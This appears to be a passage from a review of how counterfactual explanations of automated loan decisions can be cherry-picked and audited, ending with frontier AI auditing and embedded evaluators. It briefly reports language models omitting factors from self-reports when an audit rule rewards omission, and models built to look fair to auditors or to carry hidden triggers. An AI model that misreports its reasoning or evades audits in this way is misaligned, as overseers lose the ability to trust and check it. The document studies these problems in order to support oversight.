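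The share of features that appeared in at least one explanation depended heavily on the type of method and hardly at all on the type of model. For the random forests, it was 57.5% among methods that aim for plausibility and 37.4% among methods that aim only for closeness. Plausible counterfactuals usually change more features, so they offer more features to choose from.

Benchmarks can't easily settle which method to use. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) observes that papers introducing new methods generally show them beating older ones on selected criteria. *CEL* (2026) makes the comparison fairer by running 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions, but a fair comparison can't determine how much extra distance is worth accepting for a more plausible result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*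 (2022) concludes that there is no principled way to choose among counterfactual explanations, which is a problem when the provider and the person have opposing interests.

A model and an input therefore don't determine a single correct explanation, though a rule chosen in advance can select one. For example, Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that ranking sets of features by preference could make the explanation unique. But nothing in the model makes one such rule more correct than another.

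## Selective explanations and whether they can be detected

When several explanations of a refusal are true, the lender decides which one the applicant reads. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues describe a fictional lender, Bob, whose model uses income, gender and years worked. Bob refuses Alice a loan. When she asks why, he says he would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan.

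But Bob had found another valid counterfactual, in which the only change was from female to male. He had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, so by his own rule he should have given her that one.

Everything Bob told Alice was true, and his advice worked. A query to the model would have confirmed it. But she never learned that her gender had affected the decision, so she had no reason to contest it.

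In some settings this freedom to choose is harmless. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the customer may use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to give one she can't contest. Barocas and colleagues point out a risk besides discrimination, which is that a counterfactual for a loan has to assume some interest rate, and the lender could choose the rate that earns it the most.

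A provider might also select explanations with good intentions, for example to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) doubt that an unregulated company should have the power to make that choice.

### Cherry-picking by whose ranking?

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a procedure. The procedure consists of the models the provider considered (F), the explanation methods it considered (A), and a utility function u that scores each explanation. Together, the models and methods determine which explanations were available for an input x:

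E(x) = { A_f(x) : f in F, A in A }

Here A_f(x) is the explanation that one method gives for one model. If a method involves randomness, each random seed counts as a separate method, so ten seeds can give ten explanations. The utility function ranks everything in E(x), and a fixed rule breaks any ties. A provider cherry-picks if it reports an explanation e with

rank(e) > 1

In other words, reporting anything except the top-ranked explanation is cherry-picking. The verdict depends heavily on the utility function. Suppose the lender in the loan example has found three counterfactuals for the applicant. With changes measured in median absolute deviations as before, they compare as follows:

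| Counterfactual | Summed distance | Euclidean distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 more income | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 5 more years in the job | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| €18,000 more income and no debt | 3.0 | 2.16 | 2 |

A letter about income is cherry-picking under either distance. Under the count, whether it is cherry-picking depends on how ties are broken. Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign that the ranking rule may be unsound.

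Intent does not matter under this definition, so a lender that sends the second-ranked explanation by mistake has still cherry-picked. Openly excluding changes to gender is not cherry-picking if the lender follows that rule for everyone, even though its explanations will then never reveal sex discrimination. Lenders have an innocent reason for such a rule, since telling someone to change gender is useless as advice. Hinns and colleagues assume that the procedure is sound and that the provider fixed it independently of the results, and they leave each field to decide what counts as sound.

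An explanation can also rank first without being minimal, because E(x) contains only the explanations that the provider's methods produce. If the lender uses only NICE with one set of past cases, E(x) contains one explanation, so it ranks first. In the earlier example, that explanation was six more years in the job, even though five would have been enough.

### When the provider discloses everything

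Only the provider knows the real procedure, so an auditor can't apply this definition directly. She sees the stated procedure and can check whether it could have produced the reported explanation and whether it ranks that explanation first. Neither check rules out "omittance", Hinns and colleagues' term for leaving parts of the real procedure out of the stated one.

They consider three levels of access, which differ in how much the provider discloses about how it generates and chooses explanations. These levels are therefore different from the distinction between internal access and query access to a model.

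At the highest level, the provider discloses its code, data, model, seeds and ranking rule, and the auditor can rerun everything. Hinns and colleagues simulated this on the Adult dataset, where a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their provider used a random forest and ran DiCE's random mode with ten seeds, which gave ten candidate explanations per person. It claimed to report the candidate closest to the original by Euclidean distance, but it avoided candidates that changed sex, marital status or relationship. The auditor recomputed the distances for ten people and found that the reported explanations weren't always the closest, which showed that the provider hadn't followed its stated rule.

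In a second version, the provider claimed to report the explanation that changed the fewest features. The auditor found nothing wrong in the same ten cases, but in the first 100 cases she found 8 in which another candidate changed fewer features than the reported one.

The difference comes from how well each utility function separates the candidates. Two explanations rarely have exactly the same Euclidean distance, but the number of changed features is a small whole number, so ties are common. The provider could often avoid the sensitive features and still report an explanation that changes as few features as the best one. Detection also depends on how many cases are checked. If 8% of cases contain a discrepancy, a check of ten random cases will miss all of them about four times in ten.

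The second result may understate how well full disclosure works, because the auditor compared only the number of changes. If the provider had declared its tie-breaking rule in advance, she could have worked out exactly which explanation the procedure should return for each person. She could then have detected any substitution in the cases she re-ran, including substitutions between tied explanations.

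An auditor should also find out when the provider chose its rule for selecting explanations. In the loan example, two standard distance measures rank different explanations first, so a rule that the lender names only after sending the letter is weak evidence that the lender selected the explanation honestly.

### When the seeds are missing

Partial access can mean, for example, that the provider shares its code without the seeds, or that it keeps the model private, so the auditor has to query it or estimate it from its predictions.

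Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor in this position could use the quality of the explanations to detect selection. They ran DiCE's random mode for 500 people, both with changes allowed to every feature and with changes restricted to non-sensitive features. They repeated this with 50 different seeds for training the model and another 50 for the search, giving 100 pairs of runs that differed only in the restriction. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one.

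A provider that hides sensitive features may score better on standard quality measures than an honest one. This can happen with DiCE's random mode, which stops at the first valid counterfactual it finds. Excluding those features from the search can steer it away from unnecessary changes, so it sometimes stops at a shorter explanation. This couldn't happen with an exact search, because removing options can't improve the best answer.

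Closeness and plausibility were similarly unreliable as signs of selection. Changing the search seed affected the results more than changing the model seed, and switching DiCE modes affected them more than changing seeds within the random mode. An auditor who sees an unusual average can't tell whether the provider selected its explanations or just used a different seed.

These tests used quality scores, but an auditor with the code and the model could also run the unrestricted search many times and count how often it changes the person's sex. If it does so for a fifth of people, 500 reported explanations without a single such change would be very hard to attribute to chance. The provider might have a legitimate rule against such changes, but would have to disclose it. This check works only for large batches, because a single explanation that doesn't mention sex is unremarkable.

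Missing seeds can also make an honest provider look as if it cherry-picked. Suppose the auditor tries a thousand seeds and finds a better explanation than the one in the letter. If the stated procedure allows any seed, the provider has cherry-picked by the definition, but it may have run the search only once and never seen the better explanation. If the auditor finds nothing better, she doesn't know when to stop, since the next seed might produce a better one.

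### When there are only letters

Applicants who pool their letters, or journalists who collect them, may know nothing about the model or the explanation method. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable when the models, methods and utility function are unrestricted. Some model and method could have produced any explanation one can write down, so E(x) contains every conceivable explanation, and no general procedure can show that none of them ranks above the reported one.

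This is nearly true by construction, and the paper immediately qualifies it by noting that computers store numbers with finite precision, so the set of possible explanations is usually finite, though typically enormous. The loan model has only three features, but with income up to €1 million and debt up to €100,000 in whole euros, and up to 40 years in the job counted in months, there are about 48 trillion combinations. Scoring them all at a million per second would take a year and a half, and real models often have dozens of features.

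As with minimality, a single counterexample is enough to refute the provider's claim. So it is still possible to catch a provider, and the result is mainly about how hard it is to clear one.

Suppose Alice meets a man with the same income and years worked, whom Bob's model accepted in the same week. The model has only three features, so the man's application is a valid counterfactual for hers that changes only gender. Bob had stated that he preferred fewer changes, so she can show that a better explanation existed by his own standard. If he had never stated a preference, she would have strong evidence of discrimination but couldn't show that he had broken a ranking rule. If the model had dozens of features, she would be lucky to find such a close match.

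### Letters that no simple model could produce

An auditor can do better if the provider has declared that its model belongs to a simple class. Hinns and colleagues measure simplicity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number n for which the models in the class can label some set of n inputs in every possible way. For linear models with two features, n is 3, so any four inputs have at least one pattern of approvals and refusals that no such model can produce.

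Their example is an exclusive-or rule, which is satisfied when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose a model approves women only if their income is above 50,000 and men only if it is 50,000 or below. A refused woman could receive a letter saying that a higher income would have been enough, and a refused man could receive one saying that a lower income would have been enough. In a linear model, extra income either raises everyone's score or lowers everyone's, so the two letters together would disprove a provider's claim to use one linear model.

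The same reasoning applies to more ordinary letters. In our applicant's two simple counterfactuals, each year in her job counts as much as €6,000 of income. Suppose another applicant's letter lists €20,000 more income or 2 more years in the job, each again the smallest change that would be enough on its own. For that applicant, a year counts as much as €10,000 of income, so no single linear model could have produced both letters.

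A low VC dimension guarantees only that some patterns are impossible, so an auditor still has to show that the letters she has form one of them. If she does, she learns only that some part of the provider's account is wrong. The model may be more complex than stated, the explanations may come from another method, or the provider may have retrained the model between letters. Bob's letter to Alice would pass this test, because a linear model can depend on gender. The test also relies on the provider committing to a simple model. Hinns and colleagues note that retail banks have long used linear scorecards, but mostly by custom, and the EU's data protection and AI laws don't limit how complex a model may be.

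### Fixing the procedure in advance

All these checks take the model as given. But Slack, Hilgard and colleagues found in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that a model can be built to treat groups unequally and still look fair to auditors who judge it by counterfactual explanations.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that constraints set beforehand will be more effective than quality measures applied afterwards. They want providers to disclose every parameter, seed and computing budget. They prefer to state budgets in iterations, because a search limited to ten seconds gets further on a faster computer. Where randomness is unavoidable, they suggest that policy should determine the seeds, or that providers should combine results over several seeds.

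Goethals and colleagues also want regulators to require disclosure of the explanation method and its settings, as a short-term measure until there are agreed standards. They acknowledge that this would reduce the provider's ability to manipulate explanations without eliminating it. The main limitation is that reproducing a result can't show that the disclosure was complete. An auditor who runs the stated code with the stated seed and gets the same explanation knows that the procedure could have produced it, but not how many other seeds or methods the provider tried and didn't disclose.

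Declaring the procedure before making any decisions would help with this. Suppose the lender files a statement with its regulator in January saying that it will use seeds 1 to 10 for every applicant, report the counterfactual with the smallest summed distance and break ties in favour of tenure. It can still run other seeds in March, but it can't report their results without departing from the statement. An exact solver would remove the choice of seeds, because the nearest counterfactual by a stated distance doesn't depend on a seed. But the lender could still have compared several rules on old applications before January and declared the one it liked best.

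Sector-wide standards would take that choice away from the individual lender. Hinns and colleagues suggest that banks, for example, could agree on utility functions, permitted changes, model classes and explanation methods. Goethals and colleagues think governments should lead this work and the people affected should have a say, since probably no explanation method is best for every purpose.

US credit law already has a partial standard, although it covers lists of reasons for a refusal rather than counterfactuals. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. But lenders can choose how to identify those reasons. They can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed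 or all applicants, or use another method that gives substantially similar results.

These two methods can disagree about our applicant. Compared with the average applicant in the earlier example, she loses the most points on income. Suppose that people who only just pass earn €42,000, have 6 years in the job and owe €9,000 on average. Compared with them, she loses 0.6 points on income and 1.2 on tenure, so tenure comes first. A notice about this small model could list both factors, but in a model with dozens of factors, the choice of method can determine which ones the applicant is told about.

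In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine how far the purpose of these notices could settle such choices. They think the purpose favours comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, since the notice has to explain why she fell short of it. But it doesn't settle how to treat factors that interact. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

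A procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo would split the joint effect equally, giving 2 points each to credit history and credit use. A notice with room for two reasons would then name missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement rule.

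Auditors can also choose checks that don't depend on what the provider reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies language models that report which factors influenced their answers, when an auditor can verify only some of those factors. If the reports determine what the auditor checks, a model can benefit from leaving a factor out. Choosing a small share of these checks without using the report removes that incentive. Tests on five language models were consistent with this, although the models followed the incentives reliably only when the researchers stated them explicitly. Similarly, a lender's auditor could test the effect of gender on a sample of refusals, whether or not the letters mention it. Bob would then gain much less from leaving it out.

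Barocas and colleagues would legally require lenders to disclose their explanation method. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty to give explanations that serve the applicant's interests. This duty would address the choices that no standard has settled, but someone would still have to detect breaches.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that any explanation method or regulation can remove all of a provider's discretion over a black-box model. If that discretion is unacceptable, they see no alternative to banning black-box models and using interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. If a lender used a model as simple as the loan model and published its formula, the applicant could work out every counterfactual herself instead of relying on the one the lender chose.

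## What an outsider can establish at each level of access

Few lenders publish their formulas, so how much an outsider can check depends on what the lender lets her see. The table compares the four claims in the applicant's letter at three levels of access.

| Claim | Explanation-only access | Query access | Internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | A single letter offers no test. Pooled letters can contradict each other. | One query settles it for the model that answers. | One run settles it for the model the lender supplies. |
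| Minimality | A nearer applicant whom the lender approved refutes it. Nothing proves it. | One nearer approval refutes it. Proof means excluding every nearer input. | An exact solver can prove it for linear models, many tree ensembles and small networks. |
| Selection | A lucky counterexample refutes it, as do letters that no model of the declared type could produce. | A better-ranked explanation refutes it, if the auditor knows the ranking rule. | With the code, data, seeds and rule as well, the auditor can rerun the procedure, but can't exclude undisclosed runs. |
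| Identity | No test. | A wrong answer on the original application refutes it. Right answers don't prove it. | The same, unless independent evidence ties the model to the decision. |

Query access helps an outsider most with checking validity, and access to the model's internals helps most with checking minimality. Selection and identity depend on what the lender did, so even a complete copy of the model is not enough to establish them.

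A lone applicant can establish the least. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that nobody can tell from a single explanation whether the remote service that issued it is hiding discriminatory reasons.

### The cost of proving minimality

Suppose a lender's model has 30 yes/no features, and a rejection letter says that changing four of them would have led to approval and changing fewer would not. There are 30 ways to change one feature, 435 ways to change two and 4,060 ways to change three, so an auditor needs 4,525 queries to rule them all out. If the letter lists six features, she has to rule out every change to five or fewer, which takes 174,436 queries. At one query a second, the first check takes about 75 minutes and the second about two days.

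Features such as income can take too many values for an outsider to try them all. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* points out more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions.

However, a good assumption can let an auditor rule out many more inputs with each query. Suppose she knows that the loan model is monotone and that the lender counts €10,000 of income or 2 years in the job as one unit. She enters four applications with the applicant's real debt: (35, 6, 6), (40, 5, 6), (45, 4, 6) and (50, 3, 6). The lender refuses them all. Because the model is monotone, each refusal also rules out every application with the same debt and no more income or tenure than the one she tested. Without monotonicity, it would rule out only the tested application. Together, the four refusals prove that no change to income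 and tenure totalling 2 units or less would have been enough. The true minimum is 2.5 units, and she needs more and more queries to rule out totals closer to it.

She could also settle for a statistical answer by testing nearer inputs at random. If the lender refuses all 3,000 that she tests, she can be 95% confident that it would approve fewer than about 0.1% of nearer inputs. This doesn't establish the letter's claim that it would approve none. If the 30-feature model approves just one of the 174,436 smaller changes, 3,000 random tests will miss it about 98% of the time, and that change might be the easiest one for the applicant.

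Whether an auditor should accept the letter's claim after 3,000 refusals depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. An auditor who presumes that the letter is true until someone refutes it would still accept it after the refusals, while one who presumes that it is unproven would require the lender to prove it. Requiring proof from the lender seems fairer when the lender chooses to write "smallest change", because the lender is usually the one that can run an exact solver.

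*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the typical company that deploys someone else's model as having the logs but not the weights or the training data. A lender that buys its scoring model from another firm may therefore be unable to prove its own claims about a counterfactual explanation.

### Which model answered?

Querying a model can sometimes show that the auditor doesn't have the same model or data that the lender used. If the auditor resubmits the applicant's original data, (30, 2, 6), and gets an approval, then either a different model refused her or the lender used different data about her.

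A refusal proves much less. An auditor who tests only the original application and the same application with €30,000 more income can't distinguish the loan model from its equally accurate rival. She would need to test an application that the two models decide differently, such as one with five more years in the job.

Old letters could help here, because each one records how the model supposedly behaves at a particular input. In a test on German credit data, Bordt and colleagues used a model built from decision trees to generate counterfactuals for one typical person. Fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision. If a lender replaced one such model with the other, an auditor who tested a stack of March letters would probably find several that no longer worked. This test would catch a lender that had carelessly connected her to its newer model, provided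 that the letters were valid to begin with.

A dishonest lender is harder to catch. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that query results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice, whereas people can act differently when tested. The guarantee holds only if the lender runs the auditor's queries on the model it actually uses and doesn't change the answers to tests it expects.

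Even with internal access, an auditor can't be sure that the model they receive is the one that made the decisions, because the lender could hand over the wrong file. An auditor with the weights can rerun past decisions and look for mismatches, preferably using refusal letters that applicants kept, which are better evidence than records the lender supplies. Even if every decision matches, the original model may have treated inputs that nobody submitted differently. Stronger evidence, such as a copy of the model deposited with a third party or a cryptographic commitment to the model, would have to exist before the dispute.

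### Pooling letters

Applicants who can't submit queries could still compare their decision letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how many cases such a group would need. The auditor in the paper receives a random sample of people's data, along with the decisions and explanations those people received, but can't choose any of the inputs.

A local explanation for a person x can be defined as a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region around x and g_x is a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. For our applicant, the region might be everyone who earns €25,000 to €35,000, has 1 to 3 years in the job and owes €4,000 to €8,000, with the rule "refuse". This explanation is accurate because even the strongest applicant in the region scores only −0.75.

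The local loss measures how often the rule is wrong:

L(E, f, x) = Pr[ g_x(x') ≠ f(x') given that x' is in R_x ]

Here f is the model, E is the method that produces the explanations, and x' is another person drawn at random from the population. The auditor chooses a threshold γ and tries to estimate the explainability loss:

L_γ(E, f) = Pr[ L(E, f, x) ≥ γ ]

With γ = 0.05, this is the share of people whose explanation is wrong for at least 5% of the others in its region. The difficulty depends mostly on the locality, λ, the smallest share of the population that any region contains.

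Their lower bound says that for any auditing method, there is some model and some set of explanations with locality λ that will defeat it. The method will give an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time if the number of cases, n, satisfies

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants and ε is the larger of two tolerances. One tolerance, ε₂, is the permitted error in the estimated share, and the other, ε₁, allows some slack in the threshold γ. When ε is small, the required number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The theorem applies under these conditions:

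- Both tolerances are below 1/48.
- The threshold γ is below 1/3.
- The locality λ is below ε₂².
- The population is non-degenerate, which means roughly that at least one feature varies continuously.

The auditor can check a rule only against people who fall inside its region. Combining weak evidence from many regions, with only a few people in each, does not work in general. The proof constructs models for which seeing fewer than roughly 1/ε people in a region gives the auditor no information about which model is in use.

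The matching upper bound says that some auditor succeeds with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

cases, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. She splits her sample in two and uses one half to test the explanations given to the other half. Here, too, the number grows in proportion to 1/λ, so large regions make an audit possible and tiny ones make it very expensive.

Regions shrink quickly as the number of features rises. Suppose the data are spread evenly and a region is half as wide as the data in each dimension. The region contains one person in eight with 3 features, but only about one in a million ((1/2)²⁰) with 20. If both tolerances are 0.01, the explicit constants in the proof guarantee failure with up to about 130 cases for 20 features, and up to about 46 million for 40. The theorem is therefore much more restrictive for models with many features.

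A simple rule may also be accurate only over a tiny region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the ball or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 dimensions, that maximum share is less than one point in a billion.

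Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that every auditing method fails on some model and some set of explanations. Their conclusion that groups of users are never in a position to audit explanations goes further than the theorem, because a real lender's model and explanations may be easier to audit. They acknowledge that Anchors explanations can be auditable for tabular data with few features. They also warn that passing their audit wouldn't make an explanation trustworthy, since a rule can match the model and still mislead.

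This bound does not apply to an auditor who can choose her own inputs. With about 400 queries at inputs drawn from one region, she could estimate its local loss to within five percentage points, regardless of the number of features. She would still need a way to generate realistic applicants in that region.

### Does the bound apply to counterfactuals?

Applying Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's result to counterfactuals is an inference beyond their paper, which doesn't discuss them. A minimality claim covers a whole region. If the nearest input the lender would approve is at distance r from the applicant, the lender refuses everyone closer than r. That region, with the constant rule "refuse", is a local explanation in the paper's sense. If distance means the largest change in any single feature, the region is a box, which is the shape used in the paper's lower bound.

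The theorem doesn't carry over directly to minimality claims, though. It concerns how accurately an auditor can estimate the share of bad explanations, and its proof uses specially constructed boxes. A single approved applicant inside the region refutes a minimality claim, and finding one could take far fewer cases than estimating that share accurately.

The reason behind the bound does carry over. People who pool their letters can test a minimality claim only against applicants who fall inside its region. If the region contains one applicant in a million, a pool of 100,000 letters has about a 9% chance of including anyone who could test the claim. If the claim is false for 5% of the people in the region, finding a counterexample takes, on average, about twenty times as many letters as finding anyone in the region.

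Counterfactual letters contain some extra information, because each one gives an input that the lender says it would approve. If that input lies inside the region where another applicant's letter implies everyone is refused, at least one of the letters is false, unless the lender changed its model in between. These inputs at most double the number of useful points, so the pool still has to grow as λ shrinks.

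Validity is even harder to test by pooling letters, because it concerns one exact input, and when features vary continuously, the pool will almost never contain a person who matches it. For a small model like the one in the loan example, pooling could still expose false minimality claims. For a model with dozens of features, applicants would probably need someone with query access to test their letters.

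### Are queries enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that query access is too weak for auditors to rely on. Ordinary tests offer no guarantees and tend to miss rare failures, such as those that only a hidden trigger sets off. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* adds that the results depend on how the evaluator chooses queries.

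Query access also doesn't show how the parts of a system work together. For example, a lender might run its model and then apply a separate rule that refuses anyone with less than a year in their job. An auditor who sees only the final decision can't easily tell whether the model or the rule caused a refusal.

Seeing the weights would help with this, but weights don't record how the lender chose its explanations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* also calls for "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. These materials matter more than the weights for checking claims about how the lender chose its explanations.

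Bordt and colleagues object to relying on explanations at all. Even the most basic check, whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, requires query access, and they argue that an auditor who has query access no longer needs the explanations. If she suspects sex discrimination, she can change the sex on a thousand applications and compare the decisions.

This is convincing for a regulator investigating discrimination, but much less so for the applicant. She may act on her letter, so it matters to her whether it is true, even if a regulator has better ways to study the model. A letter also gives an auditor one specific input to test, when there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

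Bordt and colleagues think that even full disclosure of the model, code and training data would leave the choice of explanation open. On German credit data with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

The main argument for query access is that it provides evidence about the specific model in use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares it with access to the training data, training procedure or architecture. Because of model multiplicity, none of these determines how the final model behaves. Query-based tests are also relatively inexpensive, and an auditor can reuse them when a lender replaces its decision trees with a neural network. The paper likens them to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

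The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. An earlier version of the same work, by Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, calls query access "often sufficient" but says it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. The later version calls query access the minimum for a meaningful audit and says some audits need more. The two sides still disagree mostly about how much extra access is justified, given its drawbacks.

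### Trade secrets and leaks

Companies' main argument for limiting access is that auditors could leak trade secrets or help attackers find weaknesses. Query access reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the answers also reveal the model. Someone who knows the loan model is linear can reconstruct it from three points on its boundary. She can find each point with about 20 queries by repeatedly halving a range of incomes, so about 60 queries would be enough to predict almost all of the lender's decisions.

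Cen and Alur suggest that a cap on queries might be appropriate, but a cap can also protect false claims. With a limit of 1,000 queries, an auditor couldn't complete the 4,525 tests needed for the letter whose counterfactual changes four of 30 features. For a model as simple as the loan model, even a cap of 100 queries would be too high to protect the secret.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes ways to give auditors deeper access without letting them take the model away:

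- Auditors could run their analyses on the provider's servers, through an interface that prevents them from copying the parameters.
- They could develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests for the provider to run on the real ones.
- They could work at the provider's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries.
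- They could accept confidentiality duties and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors.

All of these carry some risk. An auditor could reconstruct the parameters from some combinations of internal values, so the paper suggests a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

These arrangements would work well for checking minimality claims. An auditor could run an exact solver on the lender's computers and publish only whether the letters were correct. The applicant would have to trust the auditor, but the auditor has less reason than the lender to mislead her.

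### Access in 2026

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition is making AI companies more secretive about their data and models, which makes query-based audits more attractive. Outside researchers often have only query access, while internal teams may have full access. The paper adds that no single group has a complete view, because outsiders can notice behaviour in real use that controlled tests miss.

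Much of the debate in 2026 concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) rather than credit scoring. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors need secure access to model internals, training processes, company records and staff. They say that developers who grant access to non-public information usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can strongly influence what assessors examine and publish.

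Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and say that the top two aren't yet feasible. The first matches the best current practice, and the second, which relies less on companies' own statements, is their near-term goal for leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. An auditor would need something close to that level to be sure that a provider hadn't substituted another model or hidden unwanted explanations.

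In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the research centre GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. Testing the finished model from outside can't reveal those procedures, just as querying a lender's model can't reveal how the lender chose the explanations in its letters.

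Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators will examine the unpublished information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

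OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

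Evaluators with this kind of access could check selection and identity much better than someone submitting queries, because they could see which model a company runs and question the people who run it. But the commitments cover only a few AI developers, so they don't help an applicant with a letter from her bank. A banking regulator would have to arrange similar access to lenders repeatedly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, as would happen whenever a lender retrained its model.

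## Checking explanations by querying the system

An applicant who can submit applications and see the decisions can check part of her letter herself. More demanding checks need hundreds of queries, or a provider that explains every answer.

### Resubmitting the changed input

The simplest check is to enter the changed figures exactly as the letter gives them. In the loan example, the applicant submits (60, 2, 6) and then her real figures, (30, 2, 6). If the lender approves the first and refuses the second, the letter is valid for the system she queried.

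Repeating these queries helps only if the system is noisy. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that an insurer always quotes the same premium for the same profile at the same moment. A statistical test that counted a hundred identical queries as a hundred observations, rather than one, would greatly overstate the evidence.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a company may be testing two versions of its system at once. In such cases the auditor should submit both applications several times. Suppose the lender approves the original in 1 of 10 attempts and the changed version in 8 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the change made no difference, which here is about 0.5%. The extra income therefore almost certainly helps. But the lender still refused the changed application twice, so an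 honest letter would give an estimated chance of approval instead of saying "we would have approved your loan".

### Testing a feature the letter leaves out

The letter mentions only income, and the applicant may want to know whether her debt counted too. She could check with a paired test, which compares two applications that differ in one feature. If she submits her real figures with and without the €6,000 debt, the lender refuses both, which might suggest that debt is irrelevant.

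She would learn more by starting from the counterfactual in her letter. The lender approves (60, 2, 6) but refuses (60, 2, 7), which scores −0.1, so debt does affect the decision. The counterfactual is a good place to test because it lies on the decision boundary, where even a weak influence can change the decision. She could test sex or marital status in the same way if the application form asks for them. If the lender adds a safety margin to its counterfactuals, she would first have to move closer to the boundary.

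An auditor who doesn't know where a feature might matter can draw pairs at random. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, call a pair responsive if its two members get different decisions. Suppose a share ε of all pairs is responsive. The chance that n random pairs include none of them is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). To keep that chance below δ, the auditor needs about

n = (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

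pairs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 100 × 3.0, or about 300 pairs and 600 queries. The number doesn't depend on the type of model or how many features it has.

If decisions aren't noisy, one responsive pair proves that the feature matters. If none of the 300 pairs is responsive, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pairs are responsive. The loan model's use of debt would be easy to detect. If incomes were spread evenly from €20,000 to €100,000 and job tenure from 0 to 20 years, then in about one pair in ten, the applicant with no debt and the applicant with €10,000 of debt would get different decisions. But 300 pairs could easily miss a rule that penalises unmarried applicants in a single small town.

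### Paired audits in hiring, lending and insurance

When the feature is race, auditors usually have to signal it indirectly, for example through names. A system might treat two names differently for reasons unrelated to race, so a different output for a single pair is weak evidence that race affects the result. Auditors instead check whether the differences across many pairs mostly favor the same race.

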